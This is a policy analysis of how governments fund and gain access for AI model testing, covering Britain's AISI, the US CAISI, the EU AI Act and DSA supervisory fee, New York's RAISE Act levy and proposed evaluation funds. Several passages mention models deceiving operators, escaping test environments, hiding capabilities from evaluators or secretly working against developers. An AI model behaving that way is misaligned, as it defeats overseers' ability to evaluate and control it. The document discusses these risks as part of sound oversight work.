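A government can test models itself and pay for the work from taxes, instead of making developers hire reviewers. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. They resemble the hypothetical public laboratory with no right of access, except that their money comes from taxes instead of a levy.

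### Britain has money but no right of access

AISI is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its annual budget of £66 million is just under £1 per British resident. In October 2026, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spread the new money evenly over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise by about 60%, to £106 million.

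More funding doesn't guarantee an institute access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 25 September 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The earlier example of the $10 million test shows why a developer might refuse even a free test. If AISI ran the test at public expense, the developer would gain $2 million from the lower risk and pay nothing. But if testing delayed the release and $5 million of profit went to a rival, the developer would be $3 million worse off. It would accept only if the delay cost it less than $2 million, which might be possible if AISI tested an unfinished version while the developer completed its own checks. A public tester that relies on voluntary cooperation therefore has a reason to be quick and undemanding,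 even though no developer pays it.

AISI can still influence the government directly, with access that few private evaluators could get. In November, its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

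### Why Britain has no testing mandate

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, did not announce a frontier AI bill on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

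He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Before then, AISI will publish details of proposed international standards.

The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The bill mainly regulates organizations that an AI-assisted attack might hit, and a developer could comply with it without submitting a model to AISI.

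An international agreement could reduce free riding between countries. It would also spare Britain from acting alone against mostly American companies that could delay their British launches. But Burnham himself accepted that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. A British law that made testing a condition of sale would give AISI a right of access sooner, although companies could more credibly threaten to withhold a model from Britain than from the United States or the European Union.

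### A small American centre under political pressure

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, when leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. In autumn 2026, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

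The American institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is about 3 cents per American. The fees for two new drug applications would almost cover it. METR raised seven times as much in commitments in six months.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). The head of NIST now also acts as CAISI's director.

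In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said that CAISI's officials had begun answering informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Either view could be right, but a director whom the White House can dismiss within days would find it hard to publish unwelcome findings.

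CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. CAISI still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency for cases in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The practices draw on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models.

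### A chemistry test built with a private company

A small public body can do more by working with a company, as CAISI did with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Together they built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models were generally about 50% accurate and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, chance would typically move a score by no more than about four points either way, so the best models were clearly better than the typical one.

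The results on safeguards were more worrying. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These figures show that a public body can help create a test that developers haven't already trained their models to pass. Scale kept the questions private to keep developers from training on them. The figures don't measure how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, because answering questions is only part of that work.

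But Scale, not CAISI, ran the models, and Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. CAISI could repeat a random sample of the tests itself, a check like the one that caught false readings in Gujarat, but this would take more staff than a $10 million budget comfortably allows.

Testing AI agents takes even more work. Sayash Kapoor, who researches such tests, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Evaluators now need to examine every step, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way.

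### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework for voluntary testing. Participating developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to MeriTalk, the order prohibits using the framework to require licences, preclearance or permits for new models.

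Thirty days could be enough for a serious test, since the AEF-1 standard often calls for 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer a week or no time at all.

The White House finalised the framework on 3 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures that testers would use or the starting date. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities, so it may not cover a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

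Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them, but those reasons don't apply to the basic terms of the tests. Without knowing which developers took part, how long testers had and what happened to their findings, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has ever delayed a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

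The administration has since turned to private auditors as well. On 3 December, it met the companies that signed the White House accord in September. They agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is also voluntary, and a developer could satisfy it without giving CAISI any access.

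### Three proposals for compulsory testing

Members of Congress have proposed making developers submit their models. Two of the proposals are bills, while Senator Maria Cantwell's is a set of principles without legislative text.

| | American AI Security Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA | The Department of Energy | The government and third parties, under NIST standards |
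| When | Before release and after substantial changes | Before deployment | Continuously |
| What backs up the duty | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | A ban on deployment and daily fines for developers that don't take part | Undecided, but possibly civil or criminal penalties |

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA, the US electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, access to each covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as full access.

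The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. This is stronger in one respect than the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer release a model before its reviewer reported. But the listed dangers do not include a model deceiving its operators or escaping their control, unless it also shows one of the listed abilities.

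Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and therefore already employ scientists with security clearances. A developer would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, but would not need a good result to deploy it. The minimum fine for breaking this rule would be $1 million a day, less than 1% of the daily revenue of a developer that earned $40 billion a year, so the ban on deploying without taking part would probably matter more.

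Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Cantwell's principles may matter more after that, because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair. Democrats will have a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues.

Cantwell published the principles on 7 October 2026. Under them, NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering catastrophic risks such as loss of control, and independent auditors would check that developers met them. The principles go well beyond a bill she co-sponsored earlier in the year, which would write CAISI into law but have it develop only voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

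### What happens when a deadline passes

The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time. The mandate would therefore guarantee a completed review before release only if the NSA had the capacity to meet the deadline.

Suppose five developers each release a model every six weeks, and a thorough review of each model takes one team four weeks. Every six weeks, the reviews require 5 × 4 = 20 team-weeks of work, and each team can supply six. The table shows the best average result that different numbers of teams could achieve.

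| Review teams | Models reviewed out of every five | Models released without a full review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

If each team had ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, four teams would cost $12 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. The bill would also require reviews after substantial changes to a model. If each developer made one such change every six weeks and each review took two weeks, the NSA would need a fifth team.

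The 30-day extension helps when several models arrive together. If all five came on the same day, four teams could finish four reviews by day 28 and the fifth by day 56. But an extension doesn't help if there are permanently too few teams, because the backlog would keep growing.

An agency with only two teams could also meet every deadline by doing shallower reviews. It would have 12 team-weeks for five models, or 12 working days for each instead of 20. Officials might prefer this to admitting they had missed a deadline, and experience with drug approvals suggests that decisions made just before a deadline deserve extra suspicion.

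The rule would also give developers a reason to oppose a larger NSA budget, or a levy to provide one, because they could release their models sooner if the NSA had too few reviewers to make recommendations. A drug company, by contrast, loses sales while FDA is late. A president or Congress that disliked the law could also make it ineffective by cutting the NSA's review staff, without repealing it.

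There is still a good argument for the deadline. Without one, officials could block a model by never finishing the review, whether because they were overworked or because the White House disliked the developer. A model can become outdated in a few months, so a long delay could have the same effect as a refusal without anyone having to justify it.

Congress could keep the deadline but reduce what a developer gains from an unfinished review. If the deadline passed before the review was done, the developer could be allowed to release the model to only a limited number of users, as in the trial stage that Guerreiro and colleagues propose. The clock could also stop whenever the developer failed to supply information. If the NSA had to publish how many deadlines it missed, Congress would at least know when the agency needed more staff.

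### Choosing between public and private testers

Gottheimer makes the best argument for public testers, which is that private evaluators lack the clearances for tests involving classified information. The government could give clearances to some private evaluators, including licensed IVOs, but it would then depend on a few companies to handle sensitive material.

Public testers are also more independent than auditors hired by developers, because they don't have to win contracts from the companies they test. But developers can still refuse them access, as happened in Britain. A mandate would remove that risk.

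Private evaluators can usually pay more and hire faster, and they can spend longer on one problem. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The NSA would need 24 people to do the same 24 person-months of work in a 30-day review.

Apollo also has more freedom to publish than CAISI seems to have. It plans two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the work but argues that these arrangements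 fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

CAISI's troubles show why people who favour private testers worry about political control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, raised a related concern, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An NSA review would add to this problem, since the agency normally works in secret. But private evaluators depend on AI companies, which can limit their access or stop using them.

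One of Cantwell's aides suggested dividing the work by type of risk. Government experts would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private evaluators might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This seems sensible, because secret knowledge matters much more for the first kind. Private evaluators would still need a legal right of access, and government evaluators would need protection from political interference, such as a fixed term for their director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each review.

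Public funding also doesn't remove every financial tie to developers. Britain is creating an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, to detect and monitor biological threats. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury. If ministers later asked the lab to help judge whether those models were safe, it would be assessing the products of two of its largest supporters.

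## The European Union: testing duties for AI models and a supervisory fee for platforms

European Union officials have a legal right of access to AI models that the British and American institutes lack. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand access to those models and fine developers that break the rules. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and makes the largest ones pay an annual fee for their own supervision.

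### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to single out the most advanced models.

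Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the extra duties that Article 55 of the Act sets for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties requires an outside tester. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission.

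### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

The call for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. Before putting a new model on the market, a signatory must normally have qualified, independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk, as well as running its own tests.

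The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most of these tests, compared with the four that SecureBio got for OpenAI's Astra. It also says evaluators should have enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

However, a signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, using quick benchmarks and its own knowledge of both models. For example, if a new model is much better at hacking but no better at biology, the developer might need an outside evaluation only for cyberattacks.

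This saves scarce evaluators from repeating work, but it relies on the developer's judgment. The older model could be one that no outsider ever tested, because the Code accepts models that were on the market before its publication if the developer knows enough about them and has no good reason to think their risks unacceptable. If the older model later turns out not to be a safe comparison, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

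A signatory can also go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and can't find a qualified one. One example the Code gives of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. Only a few hundred specialists work in the field, so a search could easily fail, and a developer that wanted it to fail could offer unattractive terms. A levy that paid to train and employ more evaluators would make this exception harder to use.

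The developer appoints the evaluator and presumably pays it, so the Code creates the same conflict of interest as the Illinois audit. An early draft gave public testers a larger role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that the draft named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, as one possible tester before release. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that some industry bodies still called the external assessments in the final Code "burdensome".

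### The Commission's power to test models and fine developers

The Commission can now request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

These fines are large enough to change the decision in the earlier example, in which a developer saved $8 million by skipping a thorough test. (Treat euros and dollars as equal here.) For a developer with €40 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so the threat works if the chance of detection and a full fine is at least

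€8 million ÷ €1.2 billion, or about 0.7%.

For an entrant with €40 million of revenue, the maximum is €15 million and the chance would need to be about 53%. But the Commission could impose much less than the maximum, and it would first have to show that the developer's testing broke the Act. The Code helps by describing what a rigorous evaluation involves, but a developer that hasn't signed it could argue that its own methods are good enough.

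The Commission's power to test models is an investigative power. Developers don't need the Commission's approval for each release, whereas drug companies have to wait for the FDA's. The Commission therefore has to decide which models to examine, and most of them will probably already be in use.

So far, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about how to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers held in reserve in case voluntary compliance falls short. Companies could fix problems quickly this way, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed anything. Enforcement of the DSA suggests that formal penalties could take years. The Commission designated TikTok as a very large platform in April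 2023 and didn't fine any platform under the DSA until December 2025.

### How many people the AI Office needs

A right of access is of little use without enough staff to exercise it. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter asked for 100 people in the unit responsible for AI safety and 200 to implement the whole Act. They praised the AI Office's existing staff but thought there were too few of them, and that nobody had time to follow developments in frontier AI because of urgent deadlines. They also wanted the Commission to copy Britain's AISI, which approaches experts directly, hires them quickly and pays them far more than government jobs usually do.

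Hogan Lovells lists no supervisory fee among the duties of model developers. Without one, the AI Office depends on the EU's general budget, where it competes with other EU spending.

The Commission's figures give a rough idea of how much a levy would need to raise. An official or temporary employee cost an average of €237,657 in 2025, including office space and IT, so 100 people would cost about €24 million a year. The team that supervises platforms spends about as much on outside experts, software and other costs as on its own staff. If the AI safety unit did the same, it would need about €48 million a year. Developers would pay an average of €3.2 million each if 15 shared the cost, or €9.5 million each if five did. Higher salaries and the computing power for tests could raise these figures considerably.

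### How the platform fee works

The DSA fee applies to online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains how it calculates each company's bill:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year, including staff, experts and software.
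2. It divides this cost among the designated services according to their average monthly users in the EU and the number of days each was subject to the rules.
3. It adds up the charges for all of a company's services and caps the total at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with combined accounts, the group's profit counts.
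4. It divides any amount that the cap removes among the companies still below their own caps, and repeats this until nothing is left.

The cap is meant to match the fee to what a company can afford. A company that made a loss has no net income, so its cap is zero.

Suppose supervision costs €50 million and there are three platforms, each designated for the whole year:

| Platform | Users | Annual profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
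|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and profitable | 100 million | €80 billion | €20 million | €40 million | €35 million |
| Large and loss-making | 100 million | None | €20 million | €0 | €0 |
| Smaller and profitable | 50 million | €30 billion | €10 million | €15 million | €15 million |

The loss-making platform leaves €20 million unpaid. The other two have 100 million and 50 million users, so they would take on €13.3 million and €6.7 million of it. But this would bring the smaller platform's bill to €16.7 million, which is €1.7 million above its cap, so the large profitable platform also pays the excess. Its total bill is €35 million, while the loss-making platform, which has the same number of users, pays nothing.

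The cap also limits the total the levy can raise, since no fee can exceed 0.05% of a platform's profit. If the smaller platform made only €10 billion in profit, its cap would be €5 million. The two profitable platforms could then pay at most €45 million together, and the levy would fall €5 million short.

### Who paid, and what the money bought

The Commission initially estimated that it needed €45.2 million for the first year. Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported that, on preliminary figures, Alphabet and Meta would together pay about €31 million, more than two thirds of the total. Amazon and X would pay nothing because they had made losses in 2022. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would also pay nothing.

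Amazon had revenue of $514 billion that year, so it could easily have paid a few million euros. X shows that a company can also create a lot of work for a regulator while its competitors pay for it. On these figures, X paid nothing, despite publicly fighting with regulators about its content. In December 2025, it received the first DSA fine, of €120 million, more than twice the whole industry's fee that year.

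The total has changed from year to year:

| Fee charged in | To pay for | Amount | What supervision actually cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | About €45 million | More than the fee raised |
| 2024 | 2025 | About €58 million | €42.6 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million | – |

The rounded amounts come from Bertuzzi's *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (2025), and the 2024 shortfall comes from Euronews (2025). The remaining figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

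By law, the Commission can spend this money only on supervising the largest platforms. In 2025, the money paid for about 138 full-time-equivalent staff, technical contracts and forensic equipment. It also covered some oversight of AI. At the end of that year, the Commission was preparing an investigation into X's use of Grok, an AI chatbot, and the risk that it would spread manipulated sexual images. But this work was possible only because Grok was part of a very large platform.

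The Commission collected the fee much more easily than it hired staff. Every company paid its 2025 bill on time, including those challenging the fee in court. But the Commission spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast for 2025, or 27% of the budget, partly because it hired people later than planned. Euronews reported that recruitment also took longer than planned in 2024, although the fee didn't cover all of that year's costs. Hiring could be slow under an AI levy too, since the Code's drafters complained about the Commission's hiring rules as well as its funding.

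The Commission will take the 2025 surplus into account in its cost estimate for 2027 instead of refunding the money directly. A two-year delay matters little for a stable industry, but evaluators' workload could change a lot in that time if many more AI models crossed the 10^25 threshold.

### The challenge by Meta and TikTok

Meta and TikTok announced in February 2024 that they would challenge the first year's fee. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the fee would cost Meta about €11 million and TikTok about €3.9 million. According to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*, Meta and TikTok complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, even if they had more users or created more work for regulators.

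They also disputed how the Commission counted users. Platforms report their own numbers, but they use different methods and some keep the details confidential. The Commission therefore used a common method based on data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures or asked for more information.

The EU's General Court ruled for both companies on 10 September 2025, but on narrow grounds. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. The Commission's mistake was to put the method in an annex to each company's bill. The DSA required it to use a "delegated act", a type of regulation on which it must consult experts from the member states, and to which the European Parliament and national governments can object before it takes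 effect.

The court didn't decide whether the cap was lawful or whether the user estimates treated platforms fairly. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, describe the rulings as procedural wins that sidestepped the companies' main complaints.

The court kept the fee decisions in force until the Commission corrected its mistake, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, so the Commission could keep the money in the meantime. The court had found no error in the duty to pay a fee, and it worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise platforms.

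The Commission appealed both rulings on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, so the 12 months didn't begin. In February 2026, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had given a new counting method lower priority. By the end of March, eleven cases about the fee were pending. Google had joined Meta and TikTok in challenging the fees for later years, and Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had challenged their fees for 2025.

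The litigation hasn't stopped the Commission from collecting the fee, but it shows how much a levy can depend on a technical measurement. Users of an AI model would be at least as hard to count as users of a platform, because many people reach a model through another company's app. A levy based on training compute would be closer to the AI Act's threshold, but developers might refuse to reveal their compute or might count it differently. A government could avoid a similar defeat in court by putting the method in the law itself, although the method would then be harder to update.

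User numbers would also be a poor measure of danger. If only a developer's own employees used a very capable model, the developer would owe nothing under a charge based on users, even though evaluators might need months to test the model.

### What a profit-based cap would do to AI developers

Fast-growing AI developers can earn billions in revenue and still report losses, because they spend so much on chips, data centres and staff. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion and spends $45 billion. Because it made a loss, it would owe nothing under the DSA's cap. The 0.04% revenue charge in the earlier example would cost it $16 million, which is tiny compared with its spending, so it could probably afford the fee.

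If the five developers in that example shared a $40 million levy equally, each would owe $8 million. If three of them made losses, the DSA's formula would raise the other two developers' bills to $20 million each. The cap would allow bills that large only if each developer's group made at least $40 billion in annual profit. If each group made $10 billion, the levy would raise only $10 million in total, and taxpayers would have to provide the other $30 million or the testers would have to do less. If all five developers made losses, the levy would raise nothing.

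Because the cap is based on a group's profit, a loss-making AI laboratory inside a profitable group would still have to pay. Google and Meta could therefore pay for the oversight of independent rivals that reported losses, even though those rivals might be just as advanced in AI and need just as much testing.

A developer would have little reason to create losses to avoid the fee, because spending another $1 billion on training would lower its cap by at most $500,000. The more realistic problem is that a developer racing to build larger models would spend heavily anyway, and its fee would fall just as its models needed more scrutiny. Its losses could also make it less able to pay for any harm it caused.

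The cap protects start-ups that would struggle to pay a flat fee. But an exemption for small companies or a fee based on revenue could also protect them, without exempting a loss-making developer with $40 billion in sales from payment.

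## Levies on AI developers: New York's law and the proposals for a common fund

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to pay for the cost of overseeing them, as the EU already requires of the largest online platforms. The money will fund an office that reads developers' reports but has no power to test their models. Other proposals would raise much more money and spend it on evaluators.

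### What New York's charge pays for

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the same threshold as in Illinois and California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will administer the Act. Each large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts with the office and renew it at least every two years. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed this statement and paid its share of the costs.

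The department will divide "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act's obligations among the developers in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and five developers qualify, with combined revenue of $200 billion. If the department splits the cost equally, a developer with revenue just over $500 million owes $1 million. If it splits the cost in proportion to revenue, the same developer owes about $12,500. The office could settle the question in the rules it is allowed to write to implement the Act.

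The office mostly receives and reviews information. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2028, the office will report each year to the governor and the legislature. It has no power under the Act to examine a model or order a test. Developers don't have to hire outside evaluators, but they must describe how they use them and disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model.

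The office might still try to spend some of the money on testing. It could hire specialists to judge whether developers' incident reports are credible, since reviewing those reports is part of its job. The Act also forbids developers from making false statements about a model's risks, so the office could argue that testing a publicly available model helps to show whether its developer has made one. But developers pay only for administering the Act's obligations, and a developer could object that a testing laboratory goes beyond that. The office can require additional reporting, which might get it more detailed test results but would not get it an unreleased model.

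The penalty for not paying is unclear. After a hearing, the office can demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If this is added to the original bill, a developer that withheld $1 million would pay $2 million in total. If it only collects the original debt, paying late costs nothing extra. A separate penalty of $1,000 a day covers missing or false statements, but not unpaid bills. Most large developers would probably pay anyway, because operating in the state without paying would be illegal.

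### The federal proposals and an early attempt in California

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also make payment a condition of developing or operating a frontier model. But its fee would cover only the cost of keeping a register of large developers. A developer that paid late could be fined $10,000 a day.

A discussion draft released a month earlier, in June 2026, proposed a bigger budget. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre receives now. CAISI could also collect fees from large developers and from the IVOs it would license. It would evaluate AI systems and could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

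An authorization provides no money until Congress includes the sum in a spending bill. Fees could protect CAISI if Congress provided less than $100 million, but they could also give Congress an excuse to provide less. The law on drug fees tries to prevent this by requiring that fees add to public funding. The summary of the draft contains no formula for the fees. If IVOs were charged, a nonprofit with ten employees might stay out of the market if it owed as much as a large consulting firm. IVOs would probably pass the cost on to developers anyway, so it would be simpler to charge developers directly.

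California considered a fee two years earlier. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Developers would have tested their own models and certified each year that they were following the law. The division would have charged for each certification, with fees limited to the reasonable cost of its work. That work included reviewing certifications and writing guidance, but not testing models.

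A later version of the California Legislature's *SB1047* kept the fees and put the division under a new Board of Frontier Models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but acknowledged the risks.

### A fund that companies would join voluntarily

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would pay for independent assessments without waiting for a new law. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips). In July 2025, they put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large listed companies pay for financial audits.

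The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. It would move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

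Koivula and Tlaie find the history of steam boilers encouraging. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a worker, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name now shared by several large German inspection companies. But the entrepreneurs had a stronger reason to pay for inspections than AI developers do, because a factory owner whose boiler exploded could lose the factory, while an AI developer might bear only a small part of the harm from its model.

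Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, so it would not be a levy. A company could refuse to join and still benefit from the testing methods that its competitors paid for. A member that disliked its assessor could threaten to withdraw its $50 million. The fund also couldn't force a company to give the assessor access.

### A compulsory fund that assigns the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want a law to compel payment. Their proposed fund would work as follows:

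1. A designation body decides which IVOs are qualified, and for what kinds of work.
2. A separately governed fund administrator bills companies in advance. Fees follow a sliding scale and reflect the expected work, including how much a model has changed and how complex the assessment is.
3. A publicly accountable body approves the budget and the fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.
4. IVOs bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator compares prices only among bids that are technically good enough, and can rotate the work among qualified bidders.
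5. The company can object if the chosen IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
6. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO finishes collecting data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits its final assessment.

This resembles the reform in Gujarat, except that the researchers there assigned auditors at random. Competitive bidding makes more sense when evaluators have different skills, but it gives the committee that picks the winner a lot of influence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that committee members serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of decisions that affect them.

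An IVO would be paid for following its approved plan with certified staff, whatever it found, so it would have no reason to exaggerate failures. But it would also have little reason to investigate anything outside the plan. Suppose an evaluator hired to test a model's biology skills notices partway through that the model seems to be hiding what it can do. The evaluator could change the plan if it documented and justified the change, but the extra work might cost more than the agreed price.

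The fund could cover such work from a protected reserve, one of its five budget accounts. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Another account would pay for reusable methods, training and grants to new evaluators, shared goods that no developer wants to pay for alone. The other three would cover the main evaluations, public reporting and administration.

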